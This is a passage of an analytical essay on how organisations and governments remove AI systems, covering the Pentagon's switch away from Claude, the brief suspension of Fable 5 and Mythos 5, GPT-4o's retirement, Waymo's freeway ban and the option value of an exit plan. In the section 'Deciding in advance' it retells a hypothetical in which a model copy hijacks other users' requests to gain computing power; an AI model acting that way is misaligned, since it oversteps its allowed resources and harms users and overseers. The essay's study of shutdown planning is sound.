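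The most direct evidence on removal comes from DoorDash, the food delivery company, which had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, and that it could move most other uses almost at once (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). This was an estimate, and DoorDash might have had reasons to shade it either way. A company under investigation may want to look independent of Chinese technology or to make a ban look expensive. Taken at face value, though, the estimate points to months for the hardest case, and the committee chairs also write in their foreword that replacing models can take "months of work".

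The third company, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. It has set no timetable, so we can't yet tell from its case how long a phase-out takes.

The case for needing years is stronger for finding the models than for replacing them. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, and the House Homeland Security Committee points out that tracing the results is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, so there were no invoices to follow. If a government banned these models, a company might need a week to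 replace one it knew about but not know that a product it bought last year contains another.

The chairs therefore recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This seems useful whatever one thinks of Chinese AI. A hospital that learns of a dangerous fault in a model needs to know which of its tools contain that model, and it may be using several such tools without knowing it.

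### Does holding the weights help?

A company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out. When it switches models, it can run the old one alongside the new one for as long as it likes, or go back if the new one disappoints. A customer of a hosted model has these options only while the supplier allows it.

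Owning a copy also limits what the developer can charge later. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This resembles Farrell and Klemperer's pattern of early discounts followed by high prices. But a company that can keep using last year's weights will pay no more for the new version than the improvement is worth to it. This protection weakens as the old model falls further behind.

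However, a company that runs its own model has more to replace if it later moves to a hosted one. It may have bought servers, trained engineers to run them, and fine-tuned the model. Much of this would still be useful with another open-weight model, so the switching cost depends a lot on which kind of model the company moves to.

When users hold a model's weights, it is harder for anyone else to remove the model. If the developer of a hosted model finds a serious fault, it can shut the model down for all customers. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning and hope that users act on it. A regulator can't shut the model down either, and has no list of who has a copy. So open weights probably make it easier for a company to leave when it wants to, but harder for a government to make every company leave. DoorDash's estimate is about a company choosing to leave, while the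 House report is mostly about a government forcing companies to.

### Where AI may differ from older systems

Most language models take and return ordinary text, so a request written for one will usually get a usable answer from another. Few older products were this easy to replace. A COBOL program needs careful translation before it can run in another language, and a spreadsheet with years of macros may not work properly in a rival's program. When switching language models, most of the effort goes into testing whether the new model's answers are good enough.

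Companies already take advantage of this by using different models for different tasks. An executive quoted by Fortune (2026) describes firms trying an open-source model for one job and Claude for another, without replacing their American models outright. According to Quartz (2026), DoorDash's research lab reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 both gave better results for less money than its older Anthropic models. Arthur's kind of lock-in doesn't seem strong in a market where customers try new models this readily. It may be stronger for the tools built around the models, where add-ons and trained users accumulate.

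AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software, could bring back some of the old problems. An insurer's claims agent might have access to the payment system, email and dozens of other programs. To switch suppliers, the insurer would have to retest each connection with the new agent and get a new security approval for each permission. The costs of connected software and security approval in the table could then be far higher than for a model that only sorts claims into three groups.

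Agents may also build a memory of their work. After two years, the claims agent might have notes on thousands of repair shops, including which ones overcharge and which send invoices late. If the notes are plain text and the supplier allows exports, another company's agent can probably use most of them. The EU's Data Act may also give customers a right to some of this material. Anything the supplier keeps in its own format, or has trained into the model, could be lost.

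Suppose the notes save five minutes of staff time on each of 10,000 claims a week. If a new agent started without them, staff would have to do about 830 extra hours of work in the first week, equal to the weekly hours of some 22 full-time employees. The extra work would shrink only as the agent built up its own notes. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in a real company. An insurer could estimate it for itself fairly cheaply by giving a rival supplier's agent a copy of the exported notes and a week of old claims, and counting how often staff have to step in.

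## What happened when AI models were withdrawn

In 2026, software developers at the Pentagon faced losing agents they had built with Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to sift through large amounts of data. The US government had ordered the military to stop using Claude. This is probably the best-documented case of a large organisation removing a language model that its staff had come to rely on. Two other withdrawals came with almost no warning. Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers in June 2026, and OpenAI dropped GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but brought it back within days.

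### How far the Pentagon relied on Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026), and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted no limits beyond the law. A federal judge struck down the blacklist on 27 August but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court upheld a designation made under a different law (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

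By the time of the order, the military had used Claude for a little over a year. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began offering Claude to the Pentagon in 2024 through Palantir, a defence software company, and began working with the Pentagon directly in 2025. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* adds that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company cleared for classified networks. Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks.

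Much of this use was fairly shallow. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It was added to existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to weapons. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* includes a reporter's view that the technology wasn't yet good enough to play a meaningful part in the US operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

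Some teams had built much more around Claude. Several people told Reuters, in a story carried by Air Force Times, that Pentagon staff widely used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, contained prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) made with Claude Code. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the software.

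### Forecasts and foot-dragging

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple. Most of the forecasts concerned the work around that step. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Replacements that took that long would have missed the Pentagon's deadline by six months to a year. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

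Many staff didn't want to stop using Claude. One contractor told Reuters that career IT people hated the order because they had only just got operators comfortable with AI. The contractor thought Claude was the best model available and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement, or deliberately delaying it, because they were still using Claude to create new workflows, which would have to be rebuilt later.

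A chief information officer at another federal agency also planned to delay, but for a different reason. This official expected Anthropic and the government to settle before the six months ran out, which would make any money spent on leaving a waste. Officials and contractors were also discussing how to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. That is sensible for anyone who thinks the order may not last, but maintaining the old connections and prompts takes extra work. Such doubts among the government's own staff made its option to leave less credible.

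### When did Claude leave Maven?

The Pentagon finished much sooner than Saunders had suggested, but slightly after its own six-month deadline, which fell on 27 August counting from the first announcement or in early September counting from the formal designation. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "about 90%" of the move was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It isn't clear whether Michael was counting systems, users or tasks, and the remaining 10% could have included the hardest cases. In early October, a little over seven months after the first order, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

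Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish version of the BBC's report, confirms that Maven had to migrate to other models. But the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven the week before.

Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir may have moved Maven's main tasks during the summer and left Claude in some workflows that few people used. Michael's timing is possible but tight, since Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. Michael had led the talks with Anthropic and had an interest in making the removal look easy. The BBC's sources contradicted an official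 account, and outsiders cannot check what they saw. The date of Maven's last request to Claude would settle the question, and Palantir's logs should contain it. An organisation checking whether it has removed a model should probably use the date of its own last request to that model, since a manager can declare a migration finished while a forgotten process keeps calling the old system.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). His statement is weak evidence because Palantir holds Maven-related contracts that could be worth more than $1 billion, although a serious failure in a targeting system would have been hard to hide.

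The longer forecasts were wrong, perhaps partly because the substitutes were further along than Saunders assumed. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that xAI won approval for classified use in the same week as the order, and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of it. The Pentagon's leaders also badly wanted the move to succeed, and ordinary software projects may not have that backing. The leaders may have saved time by shortening the usual security reviews, which would have meant accepting more risk. A hospital or bank under strict supervision might not have that choice.

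### What the Pentagon got in exchange

Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. The contractor had told Reuters nearly the opposite in the spring. Both had reasons to slant their accounts, but the models had also changed. Over six months, a substitute that starts out worse can overtake the model it replaces, especially if the customer has stopped installing new versions of the old one. A long notice period therefore helps an AI customer even if the customer only waits, though the customer can't know in advance which supplier will improve.

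One official told Vincent that they got as much done with Claude at home in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. Most of that twelvefold gap probably wasn't caused by Claude's removal. The official was describing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, and complained that it had no programming interface, couldn't run agents and had no access to email. Claude would also be slow to use under those restrictions.

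People who have used one model for months learn where it tends to go wrong. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The risk is greatest in the first weeks and among expert users, who know the old model best. The Pentagon could have measured this by inserting known errors into the new model's output and counting how many its analysts caught, but no such results are public.

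Contractors bore a large part of the expense. The Pentagon told them to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products, much like the "bill of materials" that the House chairs want for Chinese models, and to start winding down their use. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. An investor told CNBC that ten defence start-ups in its portfolio were replacing Claude in their military work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Anthropic says that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. This is also the main argument for keeping several suppliers.

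### Three days with Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 too quickly for customers to delay. It had released both on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos went to selected organisations with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. It disabled both for everyone that evening (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

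The order didn't cover US citizens. They lost access anyway because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). So the size of the outage depended partly on what the supplier knew about its customers. A supplier that already kept verified records of nationality might have left most American companies online, though its customers would have had less privacy.

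Requests to the models began to fail straight away. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* describes the programmer Simon Willison logging his last successful request before the next returned an error. Vercel, which gives developers access to many models through a single gateway, suspended Fable for all its users and told them it didn't know if or when the model would return. The loss lasted only 19 days, but an organisation that doesn't know whether a model will return has to act as if the loss is permanent.

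Most customers had an easy fallback because Anthropic's other models kept working. Developers were usually advised to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. This was close to a version rollback, with the supplier still running the older version. Fable had been passing some sensitive requests to Opus 4.8 all along, in fewer than 5% of sessions by Anthropic's count, according to gmagazine (2026). Many customers must also have been using Opus 4.8 or a similar model until 9 June, so they could go back to prompts and tests that were only a few days old. If they had used Fable for two years, those prompts and tests would have been out of date.

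The switch would have taken more work where companies had built the models into internal tools and agents. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that such systems might send requests to a restricted model automatically, or let foreign employees use it indirectly. A company would need to find all such systems before it could safely turn Fable on again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

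### The security teams

The strongest complaints came from people who defend computer systems. A preview of Mythos had been available to selected organisations since April, and earlier in June Anthropic had opened the model to more than 150 organisations. Some therefore had about two months, rather than three days, to build it into their work. They were using it to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes a letter in which more than a hundred technology and security executives complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

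It is hard to tell how much damage this did. Nobody has published a count of weaknesses that went unfixed during those 19 days, and the executives were lobbying to get the models back. Anthropic's defence also weakens the executives' case somewhat. It argued that the dangerous behaviour behind the order amounted to finding a few minor, already known weaknesses, and that other public models could find them too. If other models were just as good at this, defenders lost little by switching. But Anthropic was talking about one narrow demonstration, and Mythos may have been far better than the alternatives at harder searches. In that case, the best available substitute could have been good at most tasks but inadequate for the one that mattered to these users.

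*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let the most sensitive users, a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, return to Mythos 5 first. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited slightly longer.

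When Fable came back, Anthropic had added safeguards that blocked more cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users soon complained about blocked biology questions and tighter restrictions on coding. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would also go to Opus 4.8. A customer that had tested Fable in June would therefore have been unwise to rely on those results in July. A withdrawn model that returns under the same name can need nearly as much checking as a new one.

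Customers also lost some of what they had paid for. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered refunds, though other accounts of the shutdown don't mention them. A refund would cover the subscription but not the hours developers spent changing their software twice in three weeks.

### GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been the main model in ChatGPT for most of the 15 months since its launch in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Anyone who opened ChatGPT got the new model, which OpenAI considered better at almost everything.

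Many users protested online when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some had tuned their prompts and writing routines to GPT-4o. Others missed its warmer tone, and a smaller number thought of it as a friend or companion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the next day that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and later promised plenty of notice before any future removal. Free users remained on GPT-5.

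OpenAI could reverse itself this quickly because it had never stopped running the model. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, so restoring it in ChatGPT meant little more than putting an option back in a menu. Users couldn't do this themselves. Their only leverage was to complain in public and cancel their subscriptions, which was enough to get the model restored.

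The return lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 was paying, about 2% of those who had the option would have been choosing it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% was several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal.

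OpenAI had carried out a staged withdrawal without quite meaning to. By February, most people had moved to newer models, which OpenAI had meanwhile given a warmer tone and more choice of personality. The first attempt failed even though the substitute was ready and probably more capable, because OpenAI had judged the substitute by different standards from many of its users. An employer replacing an AI system could make the same mistake by testing only accuracy, when its staff also care about tone, answer length or how often the system asks for clarification.

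### The three withdrawals side by side

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of use | About 15 months on classified networks | Three days, or about two months for organisations with the Mythos preview | About 15 months before the first withdrawal |
| Depth of integration | Mostly chatbot use, but also agents, workflows and parts of Maven | Shallow for most customers, deeper in some security teams | Few links to other software, but strong habits and some personal attachment |
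| Available substitute | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, after security approval | Opus 4.8 immediately, or a rival's model | GPT-5 immediately |
| Notice | Six months | None | None in 2025, 15 days in 2026 |
| Who bore the cost | Military staff, contractors and Anthropic | Security teams, developers and Anthropic | Users, especially those attached to the model |
| Outcome | Use ended after about seven months | Both models returned after 19 days | Returned within days, retired six months later |

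Length of use doesn't explain the differences very well. The military and ChatGPT's users had both used their models for about 15 months, but the military needed another seven months to leave, while a ChatGPT user could switch in seconds. Integration seems to matter more, along with the security approvals that any replacement needed. Three cases aren't enough to separate the causes, though, because the Pentagon had both the deepest integration and the longest notice. Nobody knows how it would have coped if Claude had stopped suddenly during operations in Iran. Semafor reports that military planners had a similar worry, that they might lose a tool during an operation because of a supplier's rules.

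Suppliers and governments reversed two of the three withdrawals within three weeks. Officials who deliberately delayed removing Claude were betting on a reversal too, which wasn't foolish, although none came. If customers come to expect reversals, they will be slower to spend money on leaving and could be less prepared for the next permanent withdrawal.

### How much work went back to people?

Very little happened when these models were withdrawn, as far as anyone has reported. The Pentagon replaced its supplier, most of Fable's customers went back to an older model, and ChatGPT's users moved to a newer one. In each case, one AI system took over most of the work from another. The Pentagon's success is good evidence that a large organisation can change AI suppliers within months under pressure, but it doesn't show whether the same staff could have managed without AI.

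The closest example of a return to human work comes from one official in the Reuters story, who said that some tasks Claude used to do, such as searching large datasets, had gone back to people using tools like Microsoft Excel. The official considered the change wasteful but gave no figures for speed or errors. The tasks were also a favourable case for returning work to people, since most of the staff had probably done them in Excel little more than a year earlier, whereas the Finnish accountants had relied on their software for at least seven years.

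Even if people finished all the Excel work, they might not have fully replaced the model. Suppose an analyst used to ask Claude 40 questions a week, at five minutes each, and each question takes 45 minutes in Excel. Answering all 40 would take 30 hours. An analyst with ten hours to spare would answer 13 and never ask the other 27. Unlike unread scans in a hospital, these questions leave no backlog, because people ask fewer questions when answers take longer. To measure the loss, the Pentagon would have needed to count analysts' questions both before and after the order.

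None of the three withdrawals could show whether people had lost skills either. Three days is too short for people to forget how to review code, and ChatGPT's users didn't have to write unaided. The military kept adding AI while it removed Claude, and in July it was training sailors in Hawaii to build agents. One official told Vincent about refusing to look at any work that staff hadn't put through AI at least once. The Pentagon may well have depended more on AI by October, even though it relied much less on a single supplier.

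## Does being able to remove AI make its use safer?

The safety argument for an exit option is that an organisation may discover that a system it relies on is doing serious harm. If it can remove the system, the harm stops sooner. Otherwise it may have to keep using something it knows to be dangerous. This situation is worse than the withdrawals of Claude, Fable 5 and GPT-4o, none of which happened because the model had started hurting people at work.

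In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made an early version of this argument to AI developers. They expected pre-release tests to miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to make a released model more capable. A developer would then have to correct a model that customers were already using. The developer could block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, ban high-stakes uses or shut the model down.

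O'Brien and colleagues also saw that dependence would make these corrections harder as more people used the models for more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many customers could build anything on them. For models in longer use, the researchers wanted developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance. They also wanted service contracts to make exceptions for emergencies, so that a developer wouldn't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model to meet its promised uptime.

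Regulators have a similar problem. Suppose a regulator learns that a tool in 200 hospitals is missing a certain kind of tumour. If the hospitals can return to human reading within a week, the regulator can order a withdrawal and accept some delay. If they can't, a withdrawal would leave scans unread, so the regulator will probably let the tool keep running while the supplier works on a fix. The law may allow the regulator to stop the tool, but, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn, formal authority is of limited use over a system that people depend on too much to switch off. Regulators therefore have a reason to check whether hospitals can work without a tool before a withdrawal is needed.

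### The power to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied customers can either leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Complaints carry more weight when the supplier knows the customer could leave. Being able to remove an AI system can therefore make it safer even if the customer never removes it, because the supplier has more reason to fix faults quickly.

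The insurer with a €1.5 million switching cost had little of this power, because a rival's product was worth only about €1.2 million more to it over five years. If keeping its prompts, records and tests in good order cut the switching cost to €1 million, the insurer would gain about €200,000 by leaving, and its present supplier would have to improve its offer by roughly €50,000 a year to keep it. The insurer could take that as a lower price, or ask for faster repairs, better logs or earlier warning of model updates.

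The supplier also has to believe the customer's threat to switch. An insurer that already sends 5% of its claims to a rival supplier will be more convincing than one with an untested plan. Even a believable threat won't do much about a fault that every supplier's model shares.

Hirschman also saw that when exit is easy, the customers who care most about quality may leave first, and the supplier loses the people most likely to press for improvements. If a hospital quietly replaces a tool that misses tumours, it protects its own patients, but other hospitals may keep using the tool without knowing why the first one stopped. So a hospital that removes an AI system for safety reasons should tell the regulator and the supplier what went wrong.

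### What the option is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained why keeping a choice open can be valuable. They considered land that people could either preserve as wilderness or develop. Development is irreversible, but people who preserve the land can still develop it later, once they know more about what it is worth. This gives preservation an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Planners miss it if they ignore what they might learn. Even a planner who cares only about average outcomes, and not about risk, should count it.

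An organisation that adopts an AI system it can't remove is in a similar position to the planner who develops the land. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a serious fault will appear. If the system has to stay, the fault costs 100, in whatever units the organisation uses. If the organisation can remove the system, the fault costs 15, which covers both the harm done before the removal and the disruption of leaving. The exit option is worth

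0.2 × (100 − 15) = 17.

If there is an even chance that managers wouldn't use the option when the fault appeared, it is worth only half as much, or 8.5. More generally, its value is

*p* × *d* × *u* × (*S* − *R*),

where *p* is the chance of a fault, *d* the chance that somebody notices it in time, *u* the chance that managers then act, *S* the cost if the system stays and *R* the cost if they remove it. If the organisation also has only an even chance of noticing the fault, the value falls to 4.25. It could have excellent backup staff and still lose three-quarters of the benefit through poor monitoring and hesitant managers. Deskilling reduces the value in another way, by raising *R*. If staff are so out of practice that removal costs 60, the option is worth at most 8.

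These figures leave out the cost of keeping the option. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning to somebody who has kept a choice open from the net value of keeping it open. In this example, the value of learning is 17. If tests, practice and a second supplier cost 10, the net value is 7 with decisive managers and −1.5 with managers who act only half the time. An organisation that would hesitate to use the option might therefore do better not to pay for it or, preferably, to settle who decides when to use it.

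### When removal does harm

Removing an AI system can hurt people if the system is better than the fallback. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each woman's scans, and it helped them spot cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists without AI. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who didn't have cancer.

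In the trial figures Sánchez gives, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. If a programme that screens 100,000 women a year removed the AI, it would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening each year and need about 79% more reading. The effect on the women's health is less certain. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but that difference could be due to chance. The trial didn't measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused any trouble.

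The real cost of removal could be higher, because the trial compared AI with a service that still had enough readers in regular practice.

A faulty AI system can therefore still be better than none. Suppose an update made AI-supported screening miss one in 20 of the cancers it used to find. It would still find about 76.5% of cancers, more than two readers without AI. Going back to two readers alone would find more cancers only if the update made the screening miss more than about one in 12 of those it used to find. The trial's two percentages each have a margin of error of four or five points, so this threshold is only a rough guide. Going back to the previous version of the AI system would be better still, if the supplier had kept it.

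But a fault may affect some patients much more than others. If nearly all the missed cancers were in women with dense breast tissue, the programme could return those women's scans to two human readers and keep using AI for everyone else. If those women made up a tenth of everyone screened, and their scans took an average amount of reading, total reading would rise by about 8%, instead of the 79% expected from full removal. Partial removal also needs far fewer backup staff, so it may be possible long after full removal has become too hard.

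### Taking driverless taxis off the freeway

In November 2026, California partially removed an AI system by barring Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. Waymo had begun offering freeway rides in the state a year earlier. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban on 11 November, calling Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other cities too.

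Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the regulator added a restriction to Waymo's permit and left the rest in place. The company still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Taking the cars off freeways caused no second emergency, since passengers could take a slower route or another car. The result might be different in a city where driverless taxis had replaced most of the buses.

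Taking Waymo's driverless cars off every street might have led to more injuries. By Waymo's own count, the cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles. IIHS, an independent insurers' research institute, found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars' rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance news site, reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was less data.

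These comparisons need to be treated with care. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are on board to get hurt. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, which makes it hard to judge today's system by its past miles. Most importantly, both sets of figures are poor evidence about freeways, because Waymo leaves freeways out of its human comparison and its cars did no driverless freeway driving during the period that IIHS studied. The regulator removed the AI where it had clear signs of a fault and little evidence that the AI was safer than people, which seems the right place to start.

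It was also the second such removal that year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo paused its freeway rides, used the time to make changes and gradually resumed them from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The conditions for returning a system therefore matter as much as the decision to remove it. California now wants Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend extensive tests, ideally involving outsiders, before a developer restores a model.

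### Does an easy exit encourage haste?

People who feel protected may take bigger risks, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer might skip some tests of a new AI system because it can go back to the old one. O'Brien and colleagues worried that competition would lead developers to play down dangers, release models early and rely too much on being able to correct them afterwards. They thought the size of the effect was unclear, since some companies had delayed releases for safety tests while others had rushed products out.

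The earlier example helps show when this is a serious problem. Without an exit option, the expected cost of faults was 20. If managers always remove a faulty system, each fault costs 15, so the organisation is better off even if its haste makes a fault certain. But if they remove it only half the time, a fault costs 57.5 on average. If false confidence then raises the chance of a fault from 20% to more than about 35%, the organisation would have been safer without an exit option. The risk is greatest when people rely on the exit option in deciding to adopt a system but are unwilling to use it later.

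This calculation assumes that the organisation bears all the harm, which is often wrong. A bank that removes a biased credit-scoring system after a month may consider the harm small, but the people it refused loans won't. The protection of being able to remove the system can also weaken after the organisation has taken the risk of using it, as staff lose the skills to work without it.

Being able to remove an AI system should probably not be a reason to do fewer tests before adopting it. It could be a reason to start by using the system for a small part of the work, provided the firm has rehearsed removing it and does so again before each expansion.

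### Deciding in advance

O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary emergency to show how an organisation might avoid hesitating to shut down a model. At one in the morning, a model starts giving irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests. One copy has been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. The developer had set a limit of 3% on unsatisfactory answers, so access shuts off automatically for everyone except a few essential customers. By five o'clock the security team has worked out that somebody or something has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, but the team's leader shuts the model down anyway, because the written plan doesn't require anyone else's approval.

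In this story, people save time by deciding beforehand what will trigger a response and who can order a shutdown. Neither decision requires anyone to have diagnosed the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki also say that people can stop a system on a warning sign before they understand what is wrong. But the removal in the story is only partial, so the essential customers keep getting bad answers for hours.

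If triggers are too sensitive, people start to ignore the repeated false alarms, and unnecessary shutdowns disrupt the work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering some outputs, and a high one for shutdown. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on their work, adds that such thresholds need continuous logging and monitoring. A hospital, for example, could have two people reread any scan that its AI tool marks as uncertain, and stop using the tool only if a weekly check finds more than a set number of missed tumours.

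More than one person can have the authority to stop a system. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can pull a cord that halts it, and Amazon lets customer-service staff take a defective product off sale. In the worked example, managers would use the exit option only half the time. If two people could each order a removal, and each independently did so half the time, there would be a 75% chance that at least one would act, raising the option's value from 8.5 to 12.75. In practice they might hesitate for the same reasons, so the gain would be smaller. Two people would also raise more false alarms than one.

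A reasonable compromise is to let many people order a short pause, and to name one person who must then decide whether to end the pause. That person should not be whoever bought the system, and should have a deadline, such as one day. If they can't be reached or can't decide, the pause should continue for as long as the fallback can handle the work.

### Harm that builds slowly

A trigger works best when something obviously goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues accept that some risks, including large-scale effects on society, may never show up as clear incidents, and they are unsure whether their corrections would work against these risks.

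For a single organisation, part of the answer is to compare results with a fixed starting point. Suppose an insurer's AI system wrongly rejects 5% of valid claims when it is new, and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. If managers compare each month only with the one before, no change will look alarming, even though the rate will reach 8.6% after three years. If they have to review the system once the rate is one percentage point above the original 5%, they will act in the tenth month.

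They would also need enough data to detect the change. If skilled staff recheck 400 valid claims a month, chance alone can move the measured rate by about two points either way. Combining a year of checks (4,800 claims) reduces this to about 0.6 points. The insurer would then detect the decline later than the rule intended, but long before the third year. These checks depend on the same skilled people who would take over the work.

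The trigger for removal could also be a date. An organisation could approve an AI system for two years, after which the approval expires unless a named person renews it. If managers did nothing, the system would then be removed instead of staying in use. Renewal could become a formality, but it would at least force someone to check regularly the error rate, the cost of removing the system and whether the staff can still do the work.

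None of this does much about the gradual loss of human influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Every firm might pass its own review while the economy came to depend less and less on people. An exit option in one firm can't fix that, but it would be much more useful if governments wanted many firms to cut back on AI at once.

### Harm that removal can't undo

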